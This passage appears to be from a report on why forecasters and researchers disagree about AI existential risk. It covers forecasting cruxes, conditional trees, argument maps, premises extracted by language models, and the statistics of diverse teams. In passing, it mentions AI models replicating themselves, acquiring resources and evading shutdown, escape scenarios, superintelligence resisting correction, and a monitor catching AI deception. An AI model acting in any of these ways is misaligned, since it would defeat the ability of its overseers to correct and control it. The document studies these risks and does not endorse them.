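The two sides are now 24.9 percentage points apart. If the answer to the crux is yes, both would become more worried, but the gap would grow to 33.4 points. If the answer is no, the gap would shrink to 19.0 points. How much they should expect it to narrow depends on which side's probability of a yes they use.

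| Probability used for the crux | Expected gap (points) | Expected narrowing (points) | Reduction in D |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sceptic's, 10% | 20.4 | 4.5 | 16% |
| The study's combined figure, 21% | 22.0 | 2.9 | 13% |
| The concerned researcher's, 40% | 24.7 | 0.2 | 10% |

A consistent forecaster can't expect the answer to move her own credence up or down on average, because if she did, she should change it now. Each researcher therefore expects all the narrowing to come from the other. On average, the concerned researcher's credence would fall to 20.5% if the sceptic's 10% is right, and the sceptic's would rise to 0.27% if the concerned researcher's 40% is right.

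One sceptic in the study noticed on his own that his forecast broke this rule. He thought there was about a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change it, almost certainly upwards, so he concluded that it was too low and multiplied it by ten.

### Why the best crux closed only 5% of the gap

The forecasting question that did most to reduce disagreement within pairs was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down "in the wild". METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. One of the study's two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant.

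The median pair were a sceptic and a concerned participant whom the study calls Blake and Yael.

| | Credence now | Probability of the crux | Credence if yes | Credence if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake | 0.20% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

With a combined probability of 22% for the crux, learning the answer should reduce their disagreement by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues express this as a fall in the gap from 22.7 to 21.48 percentage points, but the 5.35% applies to D, not to the gap. Averaging the gaps directly gives 21.7 points, a fall of about one point. With Yael's own probability for the crux, the gap shouldn't narrow at all.

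Nearly all the expected narrowing between Yael and Blake comes from the case where years pass and nobody finds these capabilities. Yael then becomes less worried, while Blake's view stays the same.

People who start with a very low credence also can't expect any crux to raise it much. Someone whose credence is 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%, or more than a 0.5% chance that it will reach 20%. A sceptic may therefore be willing to change her mind and still expect, reasonably given her current beliefs, that she almost certainly won't.

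Even if METR did find these capabilities, that would settle little, because the two groups also disagree about what the capabilities would lead to. The median sceptic's estimate would move to 1%, and the median concerned participant's would be 25%. Some concerned participants would take such a finding as a sign that dangerous AI was close, and others as a sign that testing worked.

People can disagree widely even when one question could greatly reduce their disagreement, though Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that such people would already disagree less. In an example from their own appendix, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%, but both put the chance of doom at 60% if it arrives. Learning whether AGI arrives would be expected to remove about 40% of their disagreement. The small effect of the real cruxes therefore shows that these participants mostly weren't divided over a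 single event that will be settled by 2030.

Several events together might have a larger effect than one. Nobody asked participants what they would think if, say, METR found these capabilities and an AI system also wrote and released a better AI system without permission. The 5% covers only one question, so it doesn't show how large the combined effect of everything that happens by 2030 could be.

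### Why the groups had different cruxes

The questions that most affected one group's forecasts often had no effect on the other's. The median forecast in both groups was a 5% chance that, by 2030, most people who had thought carefully about the alignment problem would accept a theoretical solution to it. If that happened, the median concerned participant would lower their risk estimate to 2%, while the median sceptic would stay at 0.1%. Sceptics were more interested in whether technology capable of killing everyone was on the way, and whether an AI system had swung a democratic election of its own accord.

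People learn from a question only if it bears on a step in the argument that they are unsure of. Concerned participants tended to take it for granted that a powerful misaligned AI could kill everyone, so they wanted to know whether AI would be aligned. Many sceptics doubted that AI would seek power or could kill everyone, and would learn more from a demonstration of either. Six questions had no informational value for the median member of either group, including whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year and whether the government would require AI models to be tested before release.

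A team leader could also ask applicants how five or six specific findings would change their estimates of AI risk. An applicant whose answers differ from the team's on the findings the team studies is likely to question its work, even if her overall estimate is close to the team's.

Among questions with a 2030 deadline, the most informative one for each group was about the views of people like themselves. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their own risk estimates had halved. The median concerned participant gave this a 20% chance and would lower their risk estimate to 6% if it happened. For the sceptics, it was whether the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament would put the risk at 5% or more. The sceptics gave this a 5% chance, and it would raise their median risk estimate to 1%.

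Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants treated a change of mind as a sign of evidence they hadn't yet seen than that they were simply conforming. If a careful person who reasons as you do becomes alarmed in 2029, something alarming has probably happened. You can't infer the same from people whose reasoning you already distrust, and seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said their views wouldn't change at all.

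That question also had the most negative VOD of any in the study, but most of the effect comes from the combined probability. In the median pair, Riley gave a catastrophe 30% and Claire gave it 0.0000001%. Riley would fall to 15% if the researchers changed their minds and rise to 33.8% if they didn't, while Claire would never move. Riley thought there was a 20% chance that the researchers would change their minds, and with that figure the expected gap stays at 30 points. Claire put the chance at 1%, which lowers the combined probability to about 5%. The expected gap then widens because Riley's rise is treated as about 95% likely instead of 80%.

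### Near-agreement over a thousand years

The third explanation was that the groups expected different things after 2030. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for sceptics and 88% for concerned participants. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need people, that robots would lag behind software, and that society might choose not to deploy powerful AI widely.

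The groups came closest to agreeing on a broad set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or the typical person rating her life below 4 out of 10.

| When one of these outcomes first occurs | Concerned median | Sceptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

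The two groups' totals for the risk are close by either of two methods. Rosenberg and colleagues subtract the bottom row from 100% and report 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the other group. Adding up the sceptics' figures for the three periods gives nearly 40% instead, because medians of separate answers needn't sum to 100%.

This comparison changes both the deadline and the event. The two groups' odds of existential catastrophe by 2100 differed by a factor of 208. Also counting the milder outcomes by 2100 reduces the factor to 6.5, and extending the deadline to a thousand years then reduces it to 1.6. About 70% of the convergence on the log-odds scale comes from the broader event, so the long horizon gets more attention than it deserves.

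The groups also had different outcomes in mind. For the period before 2100, the sceptics gave their highest probabilities to outcomes in which people survive but live badly, with 4% for deliberate misuse of AI and 2.5% for unintended harm. The concerned group gave its highest probability, 12%, to an AI system deliberately causing extinction. People who agree that there is a one-in-three chance of something terrible may therefore still want to spend money on preventing different things.

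The most informative question for concerned participants, which had a later deadline of 2070, was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year. The median forecast was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among sceptics, and the highest sceptic's forecast was below the lowest concerned participant's. Yet ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four saw no difference. Some took it as a sign of dangerously capable AI, and others as proof that people had managed to control it. Forecasters who argue about whether explosive growth will happen may be neglecting what it would imply about the risk.

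### Different starting points

The last explanation was that the groups disagreed about how to think about the future in general. Sceptics usually started from the observation that the world changes slowly and predictions built on long chains of reasoning tend to fail. Concerned participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and expected much the same to happen to humans once AI is far more capable than they are.

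One concerned participant described this as a difference in what people treat as the default. In an invented example, if extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, its probability is 0.2%. If survival instead requires three things to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it, the probability of extinction is 49%. Careful people can therefore end up about 200 times apart before they have discussed any evidence about AI. Someone who does both calculations and gets such different answers learns that at least one of her lists of conditions is wrong or incomplete.

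Readers of the institute's summary questioned whether this counts as a difference in worldview. One pointed out that nobody knows whether concerned participants also trust long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only on AI, that might be special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to give a theory of why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the past. The first reader accepted this but thought it didn't help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong whoever has to make them.

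Both readers have a point, and an experiment could help distinguish between their explanations. Researchers could ask the same people about disputes unrelated to AI, including some in which superforecasters are the ones predicting a break with the past. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest a test of this kind for future work.

### How far to trust the results

With only eleven people in each group, different participants could have produced a different ranking of cruxes. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing groups of eleven at random from the participants, allowing the same person to appear more than once. The concerned group's top questions stayed near the top. Most of the sceptics' ranking was noise, although their first choice, the question about superforecasters, beat each of the other questions in about 75% of the draws.

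The sceptics had more than enough time to absorb the case for AI risk and still weren't persuaded. The concerned participants spent less than half as many hours, so it is harder to rule out that more exposure to the sceptics' reasoning would have shifted their views.

The organisers recruited the concerned group largely from the funder's network, which limits who the group can represent. People who worry about AI for other reasons might have had other cruxes. The funder's researchers were also to judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe, and whether an evaluator counted as similar to METR. Neither fact explains why the sceptics hardly changed their views, since the organisers chose people who could present the concerned view well.

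The most serious weakness is the vague wording of the cruxes. A model that "evades deactivation" might have started a spare copy on a rented server or broken into a guarded data centre. People who expect AI to be dangerous will tend to imagine the break-in, and sceptics the spare copy. Two participants could then give different conditional forecasts even though they would react the same way to any actual event.

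Answers also changed with the time people spent on them. One question asked how participants would respond if AI caused two disasters, the second much worse than the first. Concerned participants' median credence in catastrophe after such events was 37% when they had ten minutes to answer. It was 17%, below their starting point, when they had an hour, and individual answers then ranged from 6% to 90%.

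People may also not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants often expected policy changes to have little effect on their estimates, but several later lowered them because of attention from policymakers. The ranking of cruxes depends on participants' predictions about what would change their minds, so it should carry less weight than the finding that the two groups barely converged, which doesn't depend on these predictions.

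### Conditional trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes another method the institute had already begun using to look for better questions. A conditional tree starts with one event and branches according to whether it happens, so a later question can assume the answer to an earlier one. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. They asked for events that would greatly change the interviewee's estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Each event had to be at least 10% likely, in some cases assuming that an earlier event in the tree had happened.

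The interviews produced 75 questions, which eight superforecasters rated. The researchers compared 13 of the questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms, and nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than all ten. Among questions with a 2030 deadline, those from the trees were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms. The best of the 13 was whether AI would cause deaths on a large scale by 2050 and the response would be ineffective. It had 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best platform question.

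The adversarial collaboration had no such baseline, so its readers couldn't tell whether 5% was a good or poor result for a crux. The trees suggest that popular questions do far worse, though the comparison isn't very fair, because people who write questions for forecasting platforms aren't usually trying to predict extinction. The eight raters were also fairly sceptical about AI risk, so their scores show what would inform sceptics rather than what would narrow their disagreement with worried experts.

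Interviewing people one at a time also revealed subjects that forecasters neglect. Harm from AI was the subject of 20% of the questions in the trees, compared with 7% of those on the platforms. But the method took a lot of work, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews that each produce only one or two questions. The institute has opened the extinction question and four of the most informative indicators to the public in Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024).

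A tree also records how one person thinks events fit together, which a list of separate cruxes doesn't. The Effective Altruism Forum post *conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing someone else's model and filling in your own probabilities. Two people who did this could see which step they disagree about, even if that step will never make a good forecasting question.

### A joint statement by two opposing camps

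A joint list published in November 2025 sets out where two widely read and conflicting accounts of AI's future agree. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses humans. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, predicts that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can limit the risk by controlling AI systems without aligning them. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why a middle ground is hard to find.

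The joint statement came out of a workshop in July 2025, where members of both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists eleven points of agreement. Both camps thought AI might match or beat human experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years, yet still sometimes fail to book a flight in 2029. They agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that governments should watch for companies that let AI rapidly improve itself in secret.

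This group produced policies that both camps support, whereas Rosenberg's participants produced probabilities. A government could require independent audits and protect whistleblowers without first deciding which camp is right about the 2030s. The authors signed their names, so readers can hold them to what they wrote.

Some of the agreement is weaker than it looks. The authors often say that something is possible, or that it wouldn't surprise them much. Two people who give an event a 20% and an 80% chance could both agree with that. The authors also edited the text until everyone was satisfied, which tends to favour wording that nobody objects to. And people can agree and still be wrong, as experts and superforecasters were when both underestimated AI progress in 2022.

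The statement contains something close to a double crux. It defines strong AGI as AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that if anyone develops and deploys it within the next decade, their framework will have failed. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its development. But by the time this crux is settled, it may be too late to prepare for the answer. The statement's authors wrote that they were working together on measures that could tell the two futures apart sooner.

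## Arguments and disagreements extracted from text

The Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration took 22 people eight weeks. Other researchers have looked for the causes of the disagreement in what people had already written or said, which takes none of those people's time. They began by mapping the arguments by hand, and some now use language models to extract them.

### Argument maps drawn by hand

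*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) diagrams important and controversial claims about AI alignment. The boxes contain hypotheses, scenarios and research approaches, and the arrows show which of them favour or count against others. An arrow represents a flow of evidence, so a reader can accept the box at one end and reject the box at the other.

Whether someone expects the first AGI to behave like a single agent pursuing goals can affect which research they favour. AGI here means AI that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Someone who expects a single agent has more reason to expect a superintelligence that resists correction. Such a system might get round any ordinary safeguard, so its failures could be extremely hard to foresee. That favours research that aims for something close to a mathematical proof that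 an AI system is aligned. Someone who expects a collection of specialised AI services instead can put more hope in fixing problems as they appear.

The diagram has no probabilities, but the path still shows how two people who differ only on whether AGI will be an agent could argue for years about whether to fund work on proofs without noticing that this is their crux.

Readers soon found gaps in the diagram. One pointed out that it had no arrow from AI services to correcting course along the way, although better tools should obviously help with that. Cottier said another arrow was missing because the connection was too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". So a missing arrow could mean that two claims are unrelated, or only that there was no room. The diagram also left out AGI timelines. Its authors made it in Google Drawings, which can't do calculations. They hadn't designed it to guide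 what people work on, though they thought it could.

*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes a much larger map built on theirs. It covers analogies and general beliefs about AI, routes to human-level AI, how suddenly capabilities might grow, the effects of safety research, and ways people could lose control. The project built the map in software that accepts probabilities, so a change in one box could alter the estimates that depend on it.

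Getting those probabilities from experts was the difficult part. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, a post from the project, explains that experts disputed the terms. For example, they didn't agree on what a "mesa-optimiser" is (roughly, an AI system that training has turned into an optimiser with an objective of its own), so their forecasts of whether one will emerge would answer different questions. People who weren't already worried about mesa-optimisers would struggle to answer at all, which would bias the results. The team therefore started with an exercise in which people sort cards with terms on them into piles and explain their choices. At the time of the post, they had tried this only among themselves and had no good way to summarise the results.

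Even with agreed terms, few experts would answer all the questions needed for a whole map, because the number of questions grows quickly with the number of boxes each box depends on. A yes-or-no box that depends on three others needs eight conditional probabilities, one for each combination of answers, and a box that depends on six needs 64.

Later work addressed parts of the problem. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a quantitative model from the same project that separates variation among experts from uncertainty about the outcome. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents a system that extracts formal probabilistic models from ordinary prose, so people don't have to build every map by hand.

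### Extracting premises with language models

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) is the largest attempt to find disagreements in text. It uses interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests often discuss AI for hours. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its September 2026 revision covers episodes from April 2018 to March 2026.

Language models first summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. They then break the summary into conclusions and their supporting premises, and give each premise one of five labels.

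| Type of premise | What it asserts | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | What a term covers | Claims that nobody can test are speculation, not science |
| Factual | What is or was the case | Nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually |
| Causal | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive attacks by other AI systems |
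| Evaluative | What is good, bad or warranted | Extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof |

The models also record whether premises support a conclusion only together or independently. Speakers leave many premises unstated, so the models add those the argument seems to need. They did this for 76% of the conclusions.

To compare two people, the models first check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. If not, they look for pairs of premises that can't both be true. They label a clash derivative if it would disappear once the speakers settled some other clash, and root otherwise. At every stage, DeepSeek and Claude work independently, and GPT-4.1 compares their answers and decides.

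### LeCun and Yampolskiy

The study's main example compares LeCun and Yampolskiy, whose estimates of the risk are at opposite extremes. LeCun concludes that the catastrophic risks of AI are overstated and manageable through gradual development and countermeasures. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, any more than they can build a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven clashes between their arguments and classified three of them as roots.

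| Root question | Type | LeCun | Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will safety measures keep pace with AI? | Forecast | Superintelligence will arrive through gradually smarter systems | AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves |
| Can good AI systems undo the damage from bad ones? | Causal | Many groups will build AI, so good systems can fight rogue ones | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance |
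| Does the history of countermeasures apply? | Factual | Countermeasures have always followed breakthroughs | An existential catastrophe allows no second chance |

According to the models, the other four disagreements would disappear if the two men agreed on the forecast. They concern whether developers can add guardrails step by step, whether anyone can verify that AI will obey, whether better AI is safer, and whether AI resembles a turbojet or a perpetual motion machine.

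The summary is helpful, but parts of it don't hold up well. The two forecasts are compatible, since AI could improve gradually and still end up modifying itself. If Yampolskiy accepted that progress will be gradual, he would still think nobody can keep software free of bugs for a century, so most of the supposedly derivative disagreements would remain. The other two root disagreements rest on his premise that there is no second chance, and agreeing on that premise would probably settle both.

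LeCun and Yampolskiy also seem to apply different standards of safety. Engineers made turbojets very safe over decades, which supports LeCun's claim that people can manage a risk by iterating. But they never guaranteed that no engine would fail, so turbojets wouldn't meet Yampolskiy's standard. His standard makes sense if a single failure could end humanity, which suggests that their deepest disagreement is about whether people will be able to recover from AI failures.

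### What the two sides disagree about

Koçak and colleagues repeated this comparison for every optimist and pessimist who discussed existential risk. Of 209 conclusions on the subject, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. Pairing each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one gave 9,222 pairs, or 9,182 after removing pairs from the same person. The models classified 7,526 of these (82%) as conflicting and found 12,761 root disagreements among them.

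Speakers use some types of premise much more than others, so a simple count of these roots would be misleading. The study instead compares each type's share of the roots with its share of the premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy's arguments contain 23 premises, of which 12 are factual, seven causal, three forecasts and one definitional. If every premise were equally likely to cause a clash, 52% of their roots would be factual and 13% would be forecasts. One of their three roots is factual and one is a forecast, so the factual share is 19 points lower than expected and the forecast share is 20 points higher. The next table gives the averages over all pairs with at least one clash.

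| Type | Share of roots | Expected share | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% | +11.5 (6.4 to 16.9) |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% | +15.0 (11.1 to 19.0) |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% | −19.6 (−23.5 to −15.6) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% | −5.4 (−7.9 to −2.7) |
| Definitional | 4.0% | 5.5% | −1.5 (−3.9 to 1.5) |

Causal beliefs and forecasts together account for about two thirds of the roots, and almost a fifth are factual. Koçak and colleagues therefore go too far in concluding that opposing sides rarely disagree about current facts, though facts do cause far fewer clashes than their share of the premises would suggest.

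The intervals account for the 9,182 pairs reusing the same 193 conclusions. For causal disagreements, the interval is about six times as wide as it would be if every pair were independent. It should probably be wider still, because the calculation treats conclusions from the same guest as unrelated.

The method can also find disputes over values where they matter more. In the same podcast's debate about AI and human relationships, 30% of the roots were evaluative, compared with 11% in its debate about existential risk. The 30% is uncertain because the relationships debate had only 65 opposing conclusions, but it makes it less likely that the method simply misses such disputes.

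The five labels don't cover disagreements about what counts as good evidence. When the investor Marc Andreessen says that arguments for existential risk are untestable, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes how an AI system might escape, the models label one root factual and the other causal. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that the two men are partly arguing about what kind of claim is admissible, and that the labels don't capture this. The gap matters because participants in the adversarial collaboration also disagreed about how far to trust long chains of reasoning, and the podcast study may have split this kind of disagreement across several categories.

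### Human checks on the models

To check the extraction of arguments, two doctoral students read thirty of the summaries, wrote out the conclusions and premises themselves, and then reviewed what the models had extracted. In November 2025, at least one student was only partly satisfied with 11 of 109 arguments. By June 2026, the models had extracted 200 arguments from the same summaries, and both students accepted 196 without reservation. Neither student found anything the models had invented.

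This is good evidence that the models can find arguments in a summary. But a language model wrote the summaries, and the students didn't check them against the interviews. The students also saw the models' answers before judging them, which makes agreement more likely than if somebody had scored the two sets of extractions blind. Most importantly, they didn't check whether the models had identified the right disagreements or correctly separated roots from derivatives, and the study's main results depend on those steps.

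For those steps, the study reports only how often the models agreed. In 86% of pairs of conclusions, all three models agreed on whether the two conflict. DeepSeek and Claude both found 74% of the clashes between premises and gave the same type to 85% of the ones they matched. In 73% of cases, both agreed with the final decision on whether a clash was a root. If these rates are independent, the two models fully agreed on about 46% of the clashes. Thousands of pairs would partly cancel out random errors, but not a mistake that all three models tend to make.

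### From public arguments to private beliefs

Guests on a podcast may give the reasons they expect to persuade listeners, which may differ from the reasons that persuaded them. Koçak and colleagues say that they analyse expressed reasoning, and that they assume speakers try to be coherent, not that they are honest. Speakers also leave out premises. The models had to infer 42.5% of the evaluative premises, and could hide real differences if they tend to fill these gaps with widely shared values. Koçak and colleagues reply that the adversarial collaboration, where people had weeks to bring up unstated values, also found little moral conflict. That is reassuring, though its participants were a small and selected group.

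Even an honest argument doesn't show what would change the speaker's mind. LeCun, for example, has three separate arguments for his conclusion. If he gave up his forecast that superintelligence will arrive gradually, he could still rely on the history of countermeasures. A root disagreement therefore needn't be a crux. The extracted arguments also contain no probabilities, so two guests who both call a catastrophe unlikely might mean 0.1% and 10%. Researchers could learn much more by showing guests their own extracted premises and asking, for each one, how their estimates would change if it were false.

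### From podcast guests to researchers

The guests don't represent AI researchers either. They include economists, investors and media figures, all considered interesting enough to appear on a popular podcast. Only 8% of their conclusions about existential risk were neutral, whereas most researchers in Grace's survey gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Across all AI topics, the odds of reaching a pessimistic conclusion instead of a neutral one were 2.6 times as high for guests from the arts and media as for academics. For technical staff from industry, the odds were about half those for academics.

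The interviews also span eight years. The study can pair a guest's 2018 forecast that AI would advance slowly with a forecast someone else made after ChatGPT, even though the first guest might have changed their mind by 2026. Some of the clashes over forecasts may therefore come from the interviews' different dates.

These problems affect the percentages more than the list of arguments. The study groups the causal arguments about existential risk into 38 optimistic and 32 pessimistic mechanisms. Twelve speakers argued that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals that leave no place for humans. Five argued that AI won't want to dominate because people design it, whereas evolution gave humans that drive. One argued that powerful AI would still depend on human infrastructure, so if civilisation collapsed, the AI would die out and some people would survive. A team leader could go through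 such a list and ask which arguments anyone on her team finds convincing. An argument that only one podcast guest made might be one her team has never considered.

### Asking the models for their own estimates

If language models can read thousands of arguments about AI risk, a team might consult them instead of people who disagree. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models from 33 developers Grace's survey question about extinction or disempowerment, which sets no deadline. Readers can therefore compare the models' answers with those of 1,321 researchers.

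| | Language models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |
| Standard deviation | 4.6 points | 23.0 points |

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference in spread, because Kauk averaged five answers from each model, while each researcher answered only once. Based on the consistency Kauk reports between runs, single answers from the models would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, which is still only a quarter of the researchers' figure.

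The models' answers omit most of the views that make the human debate difficult. About one model in twenty gave an answer above 15.8%, compared with more than a quarter of the researchers. The same cause, loss of control over AI, appeared in 88% of the models' answers. By contrast, the AI safety and governance researchers whom Clarke and colleagues surveyed gave similar median probabilities to five quite different scenarios. A team that consulted a hundred models would mostly get the same estimate and explanation.

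The models' close agreement is less impressive because they probably didn't reach their answers independently. They learn from overlapping text, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the answers plausibly reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers align the models.

A short calculation shows how much this matters. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, then averaging n equally accurate models reduces error only as much as averaging

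n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for this question, but if it were 0.8, all 241 models would be worth about 1.25 independent estimates. With a ρ of 0.1 they would be worth nearly ten. The narrow spread can't show which is closer to the truth, since models that all repeat the same mistake agree just as closely as models that are all correct.

Newer models don't solve the problem, because their estimates vary less. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 among those released since then. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Price is a rough guide to capability, so the higher estimates may reflect something that less capable models missed, but they may also reflect differences in training text or alignment training. Kauk suggests testing whether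 the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

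## What theory predicts about hiring someone who disagrees

A colleague who disagrees could give a team views that language models mostly leave out. She could also make a good forecast less accurate, keep quiet about results she dislikes, or lose interest in work she thinks is misguided. Mathematical models can help a team leader judge which of these to expect. Some cover what happens when people average their estimates, and others cover how disagreement changes how hard people look for evidence and how honestly they report it.

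### Adding a dissenter to an average

Suppose n people estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Person i's estimate is sᵢ, and the average of all the estimates is c. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan, calls the following the diversity prediction theorem:

(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)².

In words, the squared error of the average equals the average squared error minus the variance of the estimates. The proof splits each person's error into two parts, much like the earlier decomposition of forecast variance:

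sᵢ − θ = (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ).

Squaring both sides and averaging over everyone again removes the cross term, which leaves

(1/n) Σ (sᵢ − θ)² = (1/n) Σ (sᵢ − c)² + (c − θ)²,

and moving the variance to the other side gives the theorem.

Suppose three colleagues expect AGI in 2030, 2031 and 2032, an average of 2031. If they hire someone who expects it in 2045, the average moves to 2034.5.

| AGI arrives in | Team | Average squared error | Variance | Squared error of the average |
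|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | Without the hire | 25.67 | 0.67 | 25 |
| 2036 | With the hire | 39.5 | 37.25 | 2.25 |
| 2031 | Without the hire | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 2031 | With the hire | 49.5 | 37.25 | 12.25 |

If AGI arrives in 2036, the new hire is wrong by nine years, more than any of her colleagues. She still improves the joint forecast, because her late forecast offsets their early ones. If AGI arrives in 2031, the team's forecast would have been exactly right without her, and she makes it worse. The variance is 37.25 in both cases, so the leader can't use it to predict whether the hire will help. Nor can a team count on adding variance while everything else stays the same, since this hire also raised the average error.

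The hire helps if the true date is later than 2032.75, the midpoint between 2031 and 2034.5. A leader whose own best guess is 2031 should therefore expect the hire to make the forecast worse, raising the squared error by 12.25 on average, however unsure she is about the date. She can expect an improvement only if she suspects that her team's dates are too early. That suspicion is reasonable if everyone on the team chose the career because they expected AGI soon, but then she could move the forecast later herself without hiring anybody.

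A better reason to hire is that the newcomer makes different mistakes. Page also gives a formula for the expected squared error of an average,

B² + Var/n + Cov × (n − 1)/n,

where B is the average bias, Var is the average variance of one person's errors and Cov is the average covariance between two people's errors. Suppose nobody is biased, everyone's errors have a variance of 36 (a standard deviation of six years), and the three colleagues' errors have a correlation of 0.75 with one another. Their expected squared error is 30. A fourth person just like them would lower it to 29.25. A fourth person who is equally accurate, but whose errors have nothing to do with theirs, would lower it to 19.1.

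Such a person needn't disagree with the team at all. If the team's forecast is 2031, someone who reached the same year by a completely separate method would contribute more than someone who took the team's forecast and added 14 years to it.

The LessWrong post *Collective Error = Average Individual Error* argues against the idea that Page's theorem gives people a reason to defer to the majority. The same objection applies equally to hiring, because the theorem is an identity that holds for any set of numbers, including random guesses. The apparent bonus from variance also depends on squaring the errors. If AGI arrived in 2050, the four forecasts in the example would be wrong by 20, 19, 18 and 5 years, or 15.5 on average, and their joint forecast of 2034.5 would also be wrong by 15.5 years.

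Rewards affect whether people make different mistakes. *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) simulated forecasters who each looked at a few of the many factors that determined an outcome, then voted on what would happen. In some runs, each forecaster earned a fixed sum for being right. In others, those who were right shared a pot, so each earned more when fewer people were right. Some forecasters could also copy more successful ones. The groups were most accurate when their members shared a pot and couldn't copy, even though those conditions produced the least accurate individuals. A team that promotes its best forecasters and teaches everyone their methods could therefore make its joint forecast worse. This may not hold for a team of four, where one poor forecaster has far more influence than in a large vote.

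### Why a dissenter may work harder

Averaging assumes that people already have estimates and report them honestly. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models a case where someone has to find the evidence first. The dissenter in the model is no cleverer than anyone else and has no special ideas, so any benefit has to come from how disagreement affects effort.

A leader must choose a number as close as possible to an unknown truth, and her adviser wants the same thing. But they have different priors, and both know it. The adviser decides how hard to look for evidence, and he dislikes the effort. If he finds any evidence, he can show it to the leader or hide it, but he can't falsify it. The leader then chooses her number.

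For example, suppose a leader has to estimate what share of an AI system's attempts at deception a monitoring tool will catch. She expects 60% and her adviser expects 50%. Each prior has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a test of the tool would have an error of the same size. The weight that both of them should give to the test is

ρ = prior variance / (prior variance + test variance) = 100/200 = 0.5.

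If the test shows 50%, the leader moves to 55% and the adviser stays at 50%. Whatever the test shows, it halves the gap between them from 10 points to 5. The adviser likes this because he thinks the leader is starting 10 points too high. If they will both see the result, its value to him, measured as a reduction in squared error, is

ρσ² + μ²[1 − (1 − ρ)²],

where σ² is the prior variance and μ is the initial disagreement. The left-hand term is the value of being less uncertain, which is 50 here. The other term is the value of persuading the leader, which is 100 × 0.75 = 75. An adviser who agreed with her would get only the 50, so the dissenter has two and a half times as much reason to run the test. He expects the result to bring her round to his view, while she expects it to bring him round to hers.

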